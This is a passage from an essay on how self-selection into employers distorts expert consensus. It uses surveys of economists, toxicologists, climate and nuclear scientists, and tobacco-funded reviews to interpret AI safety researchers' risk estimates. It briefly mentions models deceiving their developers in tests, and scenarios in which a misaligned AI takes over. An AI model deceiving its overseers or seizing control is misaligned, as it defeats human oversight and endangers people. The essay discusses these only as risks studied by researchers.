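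The older division among macroeconomists was mainly about how to build models of the economy, and a panel member's verdict on a one-sentence policy statement may not reveal which kind of model they prefer. Departments taught students their own approach and then hired people who had learned a compatible one, so training and hiring would have reinforced each other. Most of what is known about this division comes from economists' recollections, which can't separate the effects of training and hiring or show how large the gap was. But the professors had little money at stake, so if the recollections are right, separate training can divide organizations even without a financial motive.

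In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) avoided the problem of small panels by studying published articles. They started with economists whose political leanings were visible from their behaviour, such as donations to candidates. They trained a model to predict those leanings from phrases in the economists' articles, tested it on people who weren't in the training data, and applied it to the rest of the profession. In the 2022 version, Jelveh and colleagues reported considerable sorting of economists into fields of research by predicted party. In a 2017 draft, they also reported sorting into departments and research methods, and found that an economist's predicted politics correlated with the size of the elasticities they reported, which are estimates of how strongly people respond to changes such as a tax rise.

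The sorting by department reported in the 2017 draft is consistent with Gordon and Dahl's result. Different departments could hire people with different politics who still agree on questions with plenty of evidence. Their politics would then show in their choice of words and subjects, and in their estimates where the evidence is uncertain.

None of this shows whether economists chose their fields to suit their politics or absorbed the politics of their fields. But Jelveh and colleagues compared articles by the same author in different journals, and a similar comparison could follow safety researchers from one employer to another. Many of them publish a great deal on online forums, often for years before joining a company. Someone could train a model to estimate p(doom) from posts by people who have stated theirs, then check whether the estimates for a given researcher change after a move.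 The main difficulty would be that a company's communications staff can change what a researcher writes, so a change in the estimates might not reflect a change in belief.

### Earth scientists and the oil industry

The best-known survey of climate opinion among earth scientists found large differences by specialty. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 earth scientists to answer a short online questionnaire, and 3,146 did. Of these, 82% said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. The figure was 97% among the 77 climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 64% among meteorologists, and 47% among economic geologists, who study commercially valuable deposits.

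Critics objected that the 97% came from just 77 people, and that "significant" could mean almost anything. The choice of whom to invite matters more here. Invitations went to university departments and government research bodies, so geologists at oil and mining companies were mostly absent, and the 47% among economic geologists can't be the opinion of industry staff. Economic geologists may have known less about climate science, worked closely with extractive companies, or been used to thinking about natural climate changes over millions of years. The results don't show which of these explanations is right, but the specialties differed by 50 points among people with similar employers.

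Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer (2012), in *Science or Science Fiction?*, studied people much closer to the oil industry. They analysed answers from 1,077 members of the professional association for engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canadian oil production. They classed 36% as supporters of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, who thought people were causing climate change and wanted regulation. Another 24% thought the changes were natural, and 10% were mainly worried about the cost of regulation to the economy. Members in the oil and gas industry were less likely to support regulation.

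The respondents were a small, self-selected part of the association's membership, and most were not climate researchers. A Forbes columnist nevertheless presented the study in 2013 as proof that most scientists doubted there was a climate crisis. Lefsrud and Meyer publicly objected that their sample didn't represent scientists in general. A reporter could make the same mistake by asking a frontier company's engineers about extinction and attributing their answers to its safety researchers.

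The Alberta survey can't separate the possible causes either. An oil engineer who doubts that people are changing the climate may have joined the industry because of that doubt, picked it up from colleagues, or adopted it to avoid thinking badly of their own work.

### Toxicologists and "affiliation bias"

The term "affiliation bias" comes from a survey of American toxicologists that Nancy Kraus (later Neil), Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published in 1992. They also describe the survey in a shorter version, *Intuitive Toxicology*. They questioned 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and found that those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

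The clearest difference was over animal tests. The survey question was whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in people. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and reported the results of a 1994 British survey (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). The last column below gives an estimate of how much of the variance in these yes-or-no answers lies between the three types of employer. The estimate for the United States assumes three groups of equal size.

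| Survey | Replies | Industry: agree | Universities: agree | Government: agree | Variance between employer types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% | 8% |
| Canada | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% | 2% |
| Britain | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% | 1% |

Differences between the groups would account for about 1% of the variance in each survey by chance alone, so the Canadian and British gaps on this question are weak evidence by themselves. But industry staff were the most doubtful group in all three countries, which makes it less likely that the American result was due to chance. Even in the American survey, most of the disagreement was among people with the same type of employer.

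In the British survey, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a person's, compared with 37% of academics. Industry toxicologists were thus more likely than academics to trust animal tests in general, but less likely to trust one that had found cancer. In Canada, the three groups answered the general question almost identically and differed only when the question mentioned cancer.

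People discounting results that were bad for their employers could explain this, but there is also a more innocent explanation. Industry toxicologists did more product testing, and may have seen more alarming animal results that they believed would never apply to people. Among all the British respondents, 85.5% thought animal studies overestimate cancer risk because some effects occur only at very high doses. The word "bias" implies that the industry staff were wrong, but the surveys had no correct answer to compare their views with. In the British paper, Slovic and colleagues used the more neutral term "affiliation effect".

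Some of the other answers are hard to attribute to self-interest. British academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry staff to see a moderate or high risk in six hazards, including prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, suntanning and alcohol. Few chemical companies would benefit from their toxicologists worrying less about suntanning. The gap may therefore reflect sorting, in which people who worry less about risks in general were more willing to work in industry.

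In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics who replied but only 23% of the industry staff, and women gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards. This difference between the groups can't explain much of the gap in ratings. If women were 20 points more likely than men to call a hazard a moderate or high risk, it would account for only three points of the 15-point gap in ratings. Differences in professional experience may matter more. In Canada, academics spent more time on research, while industry staff had more experience of product testing and managing risks. Slovic and colleagues concluded that they couldn't identify the causes without a study designed for the purpose.

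Respondents to the Canadian and British surveys disagreed even when they had the same data. They received a summary of four real studies of one chemical, in male and female mice and rats, and judged how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight of the 312 British toxicologists gave the same four verdicts as the majority of an American government panel.

### Radiation and nuclear waste

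Scientists' views on nuclear risk also differ by employer. In *Politics and scientific expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) studied 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those at universities and in state or local government tended to see more risk in nuclear energy and waste than those at federal organizations, at private laboratories or in business consulting. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did, but the differences between employers remained after accounting for specialty.

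Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues appear to describe this sample in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. They wrote to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico. Response rates were high, at 67% and 75%. But both states have large federal sites that make or use nuclear materials, so "federal" employers there probably included more nuclear facilities than elsewhere. Sandia National Laboratories, which does nuclear weapons research, paid for the survey.

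Accounting for specialty rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that federal laboratories employ more physicists. It doesn't show whether the laboratories attracted scientists who already thought nuclear power was safe or persuaded scientists of it after they arrived. Working with radioactive material every day might also make it seem less frightening, justifiably or not.

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, compared groups more like company researchers and advocacy groups. They surveyed 872 scientists at four national laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos, and 865 scientists in the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has campaigned on nuclear safety since 1969. All had at least a master's degree. The survey asked how very small doses of radiation affect cancer risk, on which the data were inconclusive.

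Of the laboratory scientists, 70% thought a threshold model, in which doses below a certain level do very little harm, was most likely. So did 48% of the Union's members, more than chose any other model. The difference between the groups accounts for about 5% of the variance in this answer. That is surprisingly little, given that Barke and colleagues chose the two groups expecting them to disagree. Someone who knew only the two organizations' public positions would probably have guessed a much wider gap.

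The groups were even more alike in how they treated their own uncertainty. Barke and colleagues also asked which model regulators should assume when setting safety limits. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members recommended a more cautious model than the one they thought most likely. Less than 1% of either group recommended a less cautious one. Safety researchers with different estimates of p(doom) might similarly agree on how much caution uncertainty calls for.

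People join the Union because they support its aims, and most members presumably work elsewhere, so daily contact with each other is unlikely to have produced their views. This suggests that much of the gap came from sorting, but differences in training could also have contributed. Engineers made up 47% of the laboratory group and 11% of the Union group, while life scientists made up 4% of the laboratory group and 29% of the Union group. Barke and colleagues also mention peer influence and organizational interests as possible causes, which they can't rule out from their survey.

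Personal values, such as a belief in greater social equality, did help predict which scientists would recommend the most cautious model. Once values and specialty were taken into account, knowing which group a scientist belonged to did not significantly improve the prediction. This analysis covered only how scientists' recommendations differed from their own beliefs, so it doesn't explain the 22-point gap in belief.

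### Tobacco money and two pandemic petitions

The widest gap is in research with a direct financial link. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 review articles about the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. The BMJ reported in *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) that 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75. The difference between the two groups therefore accounts for about 57% of the variance in the reviews' conclusions.

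The percentage of affiliated authors' articles that reached this conclusion was about seven times the percentage for other authors. The BMJ wrote that affiliated authors were 88 times more likely to reach it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The study also counted articles rather than people, so a few prolific authors could have had a large effect on the result. Even so, none of the surveys of individual experts found a gap nearly this large. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had paid for them, so readers usually couldn't take the funding into account.

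The articles alone can't show whether money changed the authors' conclusions or went to people who already held them. Evidence about the industry's conduct is more helpful. A chapter published by the European Environment Agency, which expands an earlier article by Bero, describes how tobacco companies funded and published research that supported their position and suppressed or criticized research that did not. A company can fill the literature with one view without changing any scientist's mind, by choosing whom to fund and which results to release.

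The dispute over COVID-19 restrictions in October 2020 was just as bitter, but where people worked hardly predicted which side they took. The Great Barrington Declaration, by Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, proposed letting people at low risk live normally and build up immunity while protecting the vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet* days later, called this approach a dangerous fallacy. It was written by Marc Lipsitch and William Hanage of Harvard and Trisha Greenhalgh of Oxford, among others.

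Both documents attracted thousands of signatures, but the signatories chose themselves, so the totals don't show how opinion was divided among epidemiologists. The authors' affiliations show that one university could employ prominent people on both sides. Universities don't need a common position on lockdowns, and their professors are unusually free to contradict one another in public.

Funding was an issue here too. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, hosted the meeting where the Declaration was written, and critics saw this as a sign of political backing. But Gupta and Bhattacharya had questioned the case for broad lockdowns months earlier. The meeting seems to have been a very small case of sorting, in which the think tank brought together people who already agreed.

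### When an employer predicts an opinion

A researcher's employer predicted their opinion most strongly when the employer stood to gain from a particular answer. This was clearest with tobacco, and the toxicologists' answers about cancer fit the same pattern, though less conclusively. AI safety researchers at frontier companies have a financial interest through their equity, but their pay doesn't seem to depend on giving a low p(doom). Hubinger published his high estimate while working at Anthropic, and it is hard to imagine a tobacco company's consultant doing the equivalent. Nonprofits have interests too, since an advocacy group that decided the danger was small would have trouble justifying its existence to donors.

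Weak data also allowed experts to disagree, as the economists' split over fracking shows. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, an essay by Slovic, argues that scientists' worldviews and values influence their judgments, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. AI safety researchers are working at those limits. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that p(doom) refers to, so they can't check their estimates against past cases. Differences between employers should therefore be larger for p(doom) than for something measurable, such as whether a particular model can complete a given task.

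Separate training probably divided the macroeconomists, and the earth scientists had widely different specialties. AI safety is only partly divided in this way. Theorists and experimenters learn different methods and may expect different things to go wrong. But many company and nonprofit researchers do similar experiments and read the same papers, so training is unlikely to separate Anthropic from Redwood Research, though it may separate both from MIRI.

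People's employers predicted their opinions weakly where they shared a large body of evidence. Safety researchers share published papers and can all test the models that companies release, but only company staff can routinely study unreleased ones. Even with the same access, researchers might still disagree. The toxicologists who read the same summary disagreed about what it showed, and a test in which a model deceives its developers is at least as open to interpretation.

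Movement between employers should also weaken the connection, although none of these studies measured it. Most of the economists on Gordon and Dahl's panel belonged to the same national research network, so they had regular contact with people outside their own departments. Safety researchers change employers often, as the careers of Leike, Hubinger and Carlsmith show. People who move can make opinion within an organization more mixed even if they keep their own views, as Chinoy and Koenen's committed partisans did. But this happens only if people are willing to join colleagues who disagree with them.

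In the 2021 survey of safety researchers, the difference between OpenAI's six respondents and everyone else accounted for 11% of the variance in estimates. The table gives 8% for American toxicologists, but they answered a yes-or-no question, which conceals some of the difference between groups. If their underlying opinions followed a bell curve, the 8% would correspond to about 12%. The gap between company staff and others in the 2021 survey was therefore about what one might expect from a contested field with industrial employers, though six people are too few to be sure.

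The gap between MIRI and everyone else accounted for 57% of the variance, the same share as in the tobacco reviews and far more than in any of these surveys of individuals. A better explanation than funding is that MIRI is small and organized around a particular view of the problem. Working there full time also takes far more commitment than joining the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose members disagreed widely about radiation. Tobacco-style funding is an unlikely reason because no industry profits from high estimates the way tobacco companies profited from doubt.

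Safety researchers could borrow the toxicologists' pair of questions to test whether an employer's interests affect judgment. They would ask respondents whether tests of AI models generally predict how the models behave in real use, and then whether a test that detected dangerous behaviour is good evidence of danger in real use. If company staff trusted the tests more than others did in general but less when a test detected danger, a general distrust of testing couldn't explain their answers. The researchers should also ask about a test that detected no danger, because staff at advocacy groups may discount reassuring results for similar reasons.

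## Correcting for sorting when an organization reports its consensus

If people joined an organization partly because they held a view, their near-unanimous agreement may be very weak evidence that the view is correct, even if all of them are competent and honest.

### What agreement inside a selected group is worth

Take a disputed claim, such as "present methods will be enough to align superintelligence". Suppose 60% of the field accepts it if it is true and 40% accepts it if it is false, so the field's opinion is only weak evidence of whether the claim is true. Suppose also that people who accept the claim are nine times as likely as others to join organization X.

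If the claim is true, the odds that a member of X accepts it are 9 × 60 to 40, a probability of about 93%. If it is false, the odds are 9 × 40 to 60, or about 86%. A listener would hear that "nearly everyone here agrees" in both cases.

A listener who starts at 50% should move to 60% if a researcher picked at random from the whole field accepts the claim, but only to 52% if a random member of X does. Acceptance by about five members of X is as strong as evidence as acceptance by one researcher from the field, assuming the members made up their minds independently. Rejection is stronger evidence when it comes from a member of X. A random member who rejects the claim should bring the listener down to 33%, compared with 40% for a random researcher from the field.

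A listener who knew the exact level of agreement and the factor of nine could correct for the selection. Agreement of 93% means odds of 13.5 to 1, and dividing by nine gives 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the field. But nobody knows this factor for a real organization, and 93% would also result if the claim were false and the factor were about 20.

Sorting is a much smaller problem when opinion in the field tracks the truth closely. If 90% of the field accepted true claims and only 10% accepted false ones, agreement inside X would be 99% for a true claim and 50% for a false one, so near-unanimity would be strong evidence. Opinion is more likely to be this accurate on measurable questions than on predictions about superintelligence.

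### People who speak for a group

After Coxon's resignation, several Anthropic employees spoke for others as well as themselves. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Coxon and Samuel Marks on what "the people building AI" and "AI developers" believe, respectively, while Hubinger wrote "we". All three said AI could cause extinction, which is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. None cited a count of their colleagues' opinions.

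Hubinger presented his figure of more than 10% as his own, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attributes it to one researcher. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* offers his reply as proof that Coxon wasn't alone. That is true, but the two men had chosen the same employer, so the second opinion adds less evidence than it seems to. TheWrap also wrote that Marks had confirmed Coxon's posts. Marks can confirm his own view, but not how many AI developers share it.

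Nonprofit staff make a similar mistake when they treat their own view as the one that informed people reach. In a forum essay, a member of MIRI's staff asked why machine learning researchers do so little about a danger that about half of them put at 10% or more. The staff member gave mostly psychological reasons, proposing that researchers judge future AI by familiar systems, wait for somebody else to act first, and think of extinction as something abstract. The staff member also asked readers for competing explanations, and one reader suggested that many scientists give little weight to abstract arguments without more direct evidence. If so, they have a different standard of evidence, and the probabilities they give in surveys may not represent settled beliefs.

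It also cited a finding that 91% of researchers at several organizations concerned with long-term risk gave double-digit probabilities of a drastically worse future. The same reader compared this to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, and concluding that most philosophers believe in God. The 91% comes from Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* and represents about 40 of its 44 respondents. Depending on the views of the people who didn't reply, the figure for everyone invited could be from 34% to 97%.

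### The false consensus effect

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, even when they aren't surrounded by like-minded colleagues. The psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House named this the false consensus effect in 1977. In one of their experiments, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought about 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought only about a third would.

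The students' answers may have been reasonable. Another psychologist, Robyn Dawes, later pointed out that a person can reasonably treat their own choice as a sample of one. Someone who starts out considering every percentage equally likely, and then sees one person agree, should estimate that two thirds of people would agree. If that one person refuses instead, the estimate should be one third. The students' answers were close to these figures.

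Sorting makes this reasoning unreliable because colleagues are not random draws from the field. If a researcher at X and nine of her colleagues all agree, and she treats the ten of them as random draws, she would estimate that 92% of the field agrees (11/12, by the same method), when the true figure might be 40%.

Safety researchers seem unsure what their peers think. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, part of a monthly series of forum polls, reports that people the organizers had talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. Either the false consensus effect or plain ignorance would produce this. To separate the two, a poll could ask respondents for their own risk estimate and their guess at the field's average. If people with higher estimates also guessed higher averages, that would suggest false consensus. If people with the same estimate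 guessed differently depending on their employer, their colleagues would be the likelier cause.

### The dispute over the February 2026 summit

The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only event, and its organizers described their survey respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. They warned that most respondents had already decided these risks deserved their attention. They also acknowledged a bias from publishing only the answers of people who consented.

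One commenter thought the selection was much narrower than this. The commenter believed the organizers had filled the event with people who shared the outlook of one network, associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and with two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter described an echo chamber in which the organizers invite people partly for their views, give them memos by some of the network's most central members, poll them, and report that the field's leaders agree.

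The main example was AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power. Several widely read memos called for more work on it, and 73% of respondents then said it should get more resources. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

An organizer replied that it was fair to say an event about existential risk had selected for these views. The organizer also conceded that the agenda included talks on human takeover, that some of the most popular memos stressed it, and that some people answered the survey after reading them. But the organizers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and some that they had recommended at the start received fewer votes than others. Many attendees had probably thought about the question for a long time, and many had probably answered before they saw the memos or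 the full agenda, though the organizer didn't have complete data on this. The organizer thought that the effect was real but smaller than the commenter implied, and that the survey had mainly revealed how much the leaders disagreed.

Another commenter thought that this reply missed the point. There were at least five other groups that claimed to care about existential risk and that the network's outlook didn't describe well:

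- MIRI and people who share its views
- the campaigners of Pause AI
- academic machine learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and human institutions interact
- Anthropic, whose staff this commenter considered more favourable to racing than the network was

An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

The dispute combined two problems. The memos may have changed people's answers, and the organizers may have chosen people who already agreed. Comparing answers given before and after the memos appeared would detect the first problem, but detecting the second requires a comparison with people who weren't invited. The possible error from selection is large. If every respondent came from a network that made up 30% of the field, and 73% of respondents wanted more work on human takeover, the share of the whole field that wanted it could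 be anywhere from 22% to 92%.

The commenter who listed the missing groups was more worried that an event as large as the summit mixes a few real thought leaders with many other people, so the average describes neither. The commenter suggested checking whether the organizers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus from each group. Inviting them would be a good way to hear every important argument but a poor way to estimate average opinion, since sharp critics are by definition unusual.

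### Seventeen interviews without MIRI

*Big Picture AI Safety* made more effort to recruit a diverse sample but still missed one camp. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer spoke to 17 people, chosen for variety of opinion and background, for seniority, and for being easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI took part. The interviewer approached some of its staff, but none was available.

MIRI employs so few people that a random sample of 17 might easily include none of them, so its absence would hardly affect a head-count, but it mattered more for the arguments. Many interviewees criticized MIRI, and the interviewer had little chance to add MIRI's side, so a reader who took the interviews as the field's view of MIRI would have heard only criticism.

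The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than they had expected. Seven people accepted to some degree the usual story of catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did neither, partly because not every topic came up in every interview. An advocate could report 78% acceptance by counting only those who took a side, while a sceptic could report 41% by counting everyone interviewed. The percentage an organization reports for its own staff also depends on whether it counts people who took no side.

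The interviewer also asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This matters because copied opinions add no evidence. If seven of ten researchers picked from the field accept the claim in the first example, a listener who started at 50% should move to about 84%. But if five of the seven had simply adopted the opinion of a sixth, there would be only two independent opinions for the claim and three against, and the listener should fall to 40%.

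### Asking who declined to join and who left

The easiest correction is to include the views of people who left the organization or turned down its job offers. For example, an organization might have 50 researchers, 45 of whom (90%) accept some view. Ten others left in the past three years, and only two of them accept it. Including them lowers agreement to 47 out of 60, or 78%. Another 15 people turned down job offers, and six of them accept the view, which lowers agreement to 53 out of 75, or 71%. This figure still doesn't measure the field's opinion, because it omits people who never applied.

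Publicity about departures is a poor guide to what former staff think of the risk. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprinted Bloomberg column, reports that Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI warning that it was putting engagement ahead of users' welfare, but we can't infer from this how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

The reason for a departure can be unclear too. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees on October 1, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. She treats the firings as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent is limited, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. An outsider can't tell how much the employees' opinions contributed to the firings, so it is better to ask former employees the same question as current ones.

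People whom employers rejected may also disagree with the consensus. Summit attendees, many of whom run organizations that are trying to hire, broadly agreed that a lack of talent, rather than of money, was holding the field back. But according to one unpublished count, many safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the rejected applicants probably don't think talent is scarce. Both groups could be right if the vacancies are for experienced leaders and the applicants are mostly beginners.

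### Reweighting by size

A survey can also correct for having heard too much from one kind of organization. If 30 company researchers reply with an average estimate of 18%, and 70 nonprofit researchers reply with an average of 42%, the average of all 100 replies is

0.3 × 18 + 0.7 × 42 = 34.8%.

But if companies and nonprofits employ equal numbers of safety researchers, each group should count for half, which gives

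0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 42 = 30%.

Each company reply then counts as 1.67 replies and each nonprofit reply as 0.71, which makes the result somewhat less precise. If opinions vary equally within the two groups, the 100 reweighted replies are about as precise as 84 replies from a sample that already had the right proportions.

Reweighting corrects only the balance between groups. If the 30 company researchers who replied are more worried than their colleagues, reweighting gives their unrepresentative answers more weight and can make the result less accurate. It also can't correct for the absence of a group with no replies, such as DeepMind in Bensinger's survey or MIRI in the interviews.

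### How many safety researchers there are

The weights depend on the number of researchers at each organization, and published estimates of that number differ greatly. One forum post estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 2025 total, 600 did technical work. The post listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. When a reader asked why the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, the person who compiled them said they were based partly on the companies' research agendas and output, and could be too low.

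Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, used a broader definition and found far more people. Mint reports that the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. The count included people working on security or on stopping chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who took part in schemes that reward outsiders for finding bugs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but declined to supply better ones.

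The table applies the averages from the previous example, 18% inside companies and 42% outside them, to different counts of company staff. It keeps the number outside companies at 530, which is the forum post's total for technical staff at active organizations minus the 90 who work at companies.

| Count of company safety staff | Companies' share of the field | Field's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
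| 90 (forum post) | 15% | 39% |
| 373 (Glass.ai) | 41% | 32% |
| 746 (if Glass.ai found only half of them) | 58% | 28% |

Switching between the first two counts changes the result by more than six points, while reweighting the 100 replies changed it by less than five. A survey that reweights should therefore publish results for several plausible sets of weights.

The count of people outside the companies is uncertain too. A researcher at CHAI thought the forum post should have listed about 18 technical staff there rather than ten, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The post also lists the nonprofit Apart Research twice, with ten staff in one entry and 40 in the other. Besides nonprofit staff, the 530 include academics, people at start-ups and 50 staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, whose views may be nothing like those of an advocacy group.

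Even if the weights corrected perfectly for sorting between employers, they would recover only the average opinion of safety researchers, who are themselves a selected group. A commenter on the summit survey observed that people who expect powerful AI to be far away are less likely to work on its safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges that everyone it approached was at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

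### Statements against selection or interest

Statements deserve more weight if they go against the views the speaker's employer selects for, or if making them could hurt the speaker or their employer. Anthropic appears to attract worried people, so a warning from one of its researchers is roughly what we'd expect from its hiring, although it may hurt the company commercially. Jeremy Hadfield's comment that the pace of AI development wasn't yet dangerous went against the views Anthropic selects for but suited its commercial interest. When Aidan Clark of OpenAI wondered whether things were moving too fast, he went against both the views his employer selects for and its commercial interest, as far as outsiders can tell.

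Interests can be hard to identify. A chief executive who sounds worried may be acting in the company's interest, since it helps with recruitment. According to Curi, the best researchers are so scarce that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep them. She also reports that the companies let these researchers criticize rivals and discuss the race quite freely online. Such researchers risk less by speaking out than a junior colleague would.

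The existence of a dissenter is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true. If organization X has 100 members, about seven would reject the claim if it were true and about 14 if it were false, so a reporter looking for a dissenter would almost certainly find one in either case. The proportion of dissenters is informative, and so is the view of a member chosen at random, but not the view of a member chosen for disagreeing.

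### Arguments that outsiders can check

An argument that other people can check doesn't depend on who joined which organization. Other people can't check Hubinger's risk estimate, but they can check his statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic could refute that statement by publishing such a plan, and outside researchers could then look for flaws in the plan. The number of Anthropic staff who agreed with him wouldn't affect the result.

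The interviews contain several arguments of this kind. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that AI systems are very good at short tasks and get steadily worse at longer ones, so they would probably publish physics papers before they could work unsupervised for a month. Anyone who can measure task length can test this pattern. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that developers might run out of training data before larger language models reached human level. His argument could be wrong, but a listener can check it without knowing how popular it is at FAR.AI.

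Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Now they expect it to resemble a language model, and he thought they might be making the same mistake. If he is right, even a count of views across the entire field would partly reflect which recent advances had impressed people.

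### When insiders know more

A company's staff have seen things that outsiders have not. This private information should outweigh the discount for sorting if it bears directly on the question and would persuade people who didn't hold the view when they joined. It is more likely to meet both conditions for questions about what an unreleased model can do than for questions about whether humanity will survive superintelligence.

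The overall level of agreement is a bad way to detect such information. Suppose the members of organization X see private evidence after they join, and it convinces 70% of those who arrived as sceptics if the claim is true, but 10% if it is false. Agreement at X rises from 93% to 98% if the claim is true and from 86% to 87% if it is false, so in either case X could truthfully report that nearly everyone there agrees.

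A listener would learn far more by asking members who arrived as sceptics whether they have changed their minds. If the claim is true, about seven of every 100 members arrived as sceptics, and five of them have changed their minds. If it is false, about 14 arrived as sceptics, and only one or two have changed theirs. Selection makes agreement at X nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't affect these conversion rates. It would also help to ask how many members joined as believers and have since become sceptics.

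Sceptics may also convert because of pressure from their colleagues. To separate this effect from that of evidence, one could compare recruits who had access to the evidence with recruits who joined at the same time and did not. Both groups would face the same pressure, so if the evidence changes minds, more of the first group should convert.

Surprise is another sign that a consensus reflects more than hiring. Hubinger wrote that AI systems were improving themselves faster than Anthropic's staff had expected. If a company hires people who expect fast progress, and progress then exceeds their expectations, hiring can't explain their surprise. They may still have misread the evidence, but their surprise suggests that they have seen something new.

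Outsiders with the same access offer the best check on an organization's consensus. CBS News reported that the British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic hadn't shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States. If government testers, who were hired differently and hold no equity in the company, reach the same conclusion about a model as the company's staff, selection is a much less likely explanation. This comparison isn't possible for a model that only the company has tested.

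Companies also appeal to private information when there are other explanations for what they do. OpenAI moved towards supporting regulation in 2026, and a spokesperson told Curi that what the company was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. But OpenAI's researchers said they had helped push the company in that direction, and people close to the AI companies said executives had adapted to a political backlash. All three explanations may be partly true. OpenAI could support its own explanation by saying which test results changed its position and when it obtained them, even if it had to keep the details secret.

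## Deciding whether to mix views or keep them apart

A funder with money for ten more safety researchers could require every organization it supports to hire from the full range of views on the risk, or it could fund organizations that each hold a firm view without asking them to change. A research director faces the same choice on a smaller scale with each new hire.

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it. Each chemist chose sensibly, yet the community would have done better if a few had picked the method that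 looked worse.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten safety researchers can work on approach A, such as engineering on current models, or approach B, such as a new theory of how goals form in AI systems. With n researchers, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.8^n) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.8^n). The invented figures 0.6 and 0.3 are upper limits on the chance of success, and each extra researcher closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

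With all ten on A, the chance of success is 0.54. With eight on A and two on B, A's chance is 0.499 and B's is 0.108. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.501 × 0.892 ≈ 0.55.

The last two people add 3.6 percentage points if they work on A, which is already crowded. They add 5.4 points if they work on B, where they have a 10.8% chance of success that matters only in the half of cases where A fails. The gain from moving them to B is less than two points, which is a weak reason to reorganize a field, and putting too many people on B would erase it. With five people on each approach, the overall chance of success falls to 52%, lower than if everyone worked on A.

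Other assumptions make the gain much larger.

| Assumption | Chance with everyone on A | Best division | Chance with the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 54% | 8 on A, 2 on B | 55% |
| The two approaches never both succeed | 54% | 7 on A, 3 on B | 62% |
| B's ceiling is 0.5, not 0.3 | 54% | 6 on A, 4 on B | 61% |
| There are 100 researchers, not ten | 60% | 53 on A, 47 on B | 72% |

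Kitcher himself uses the assumption in the second row, mainly to simplify the algebra. His formula for the best number of people on A then becomes

N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k,

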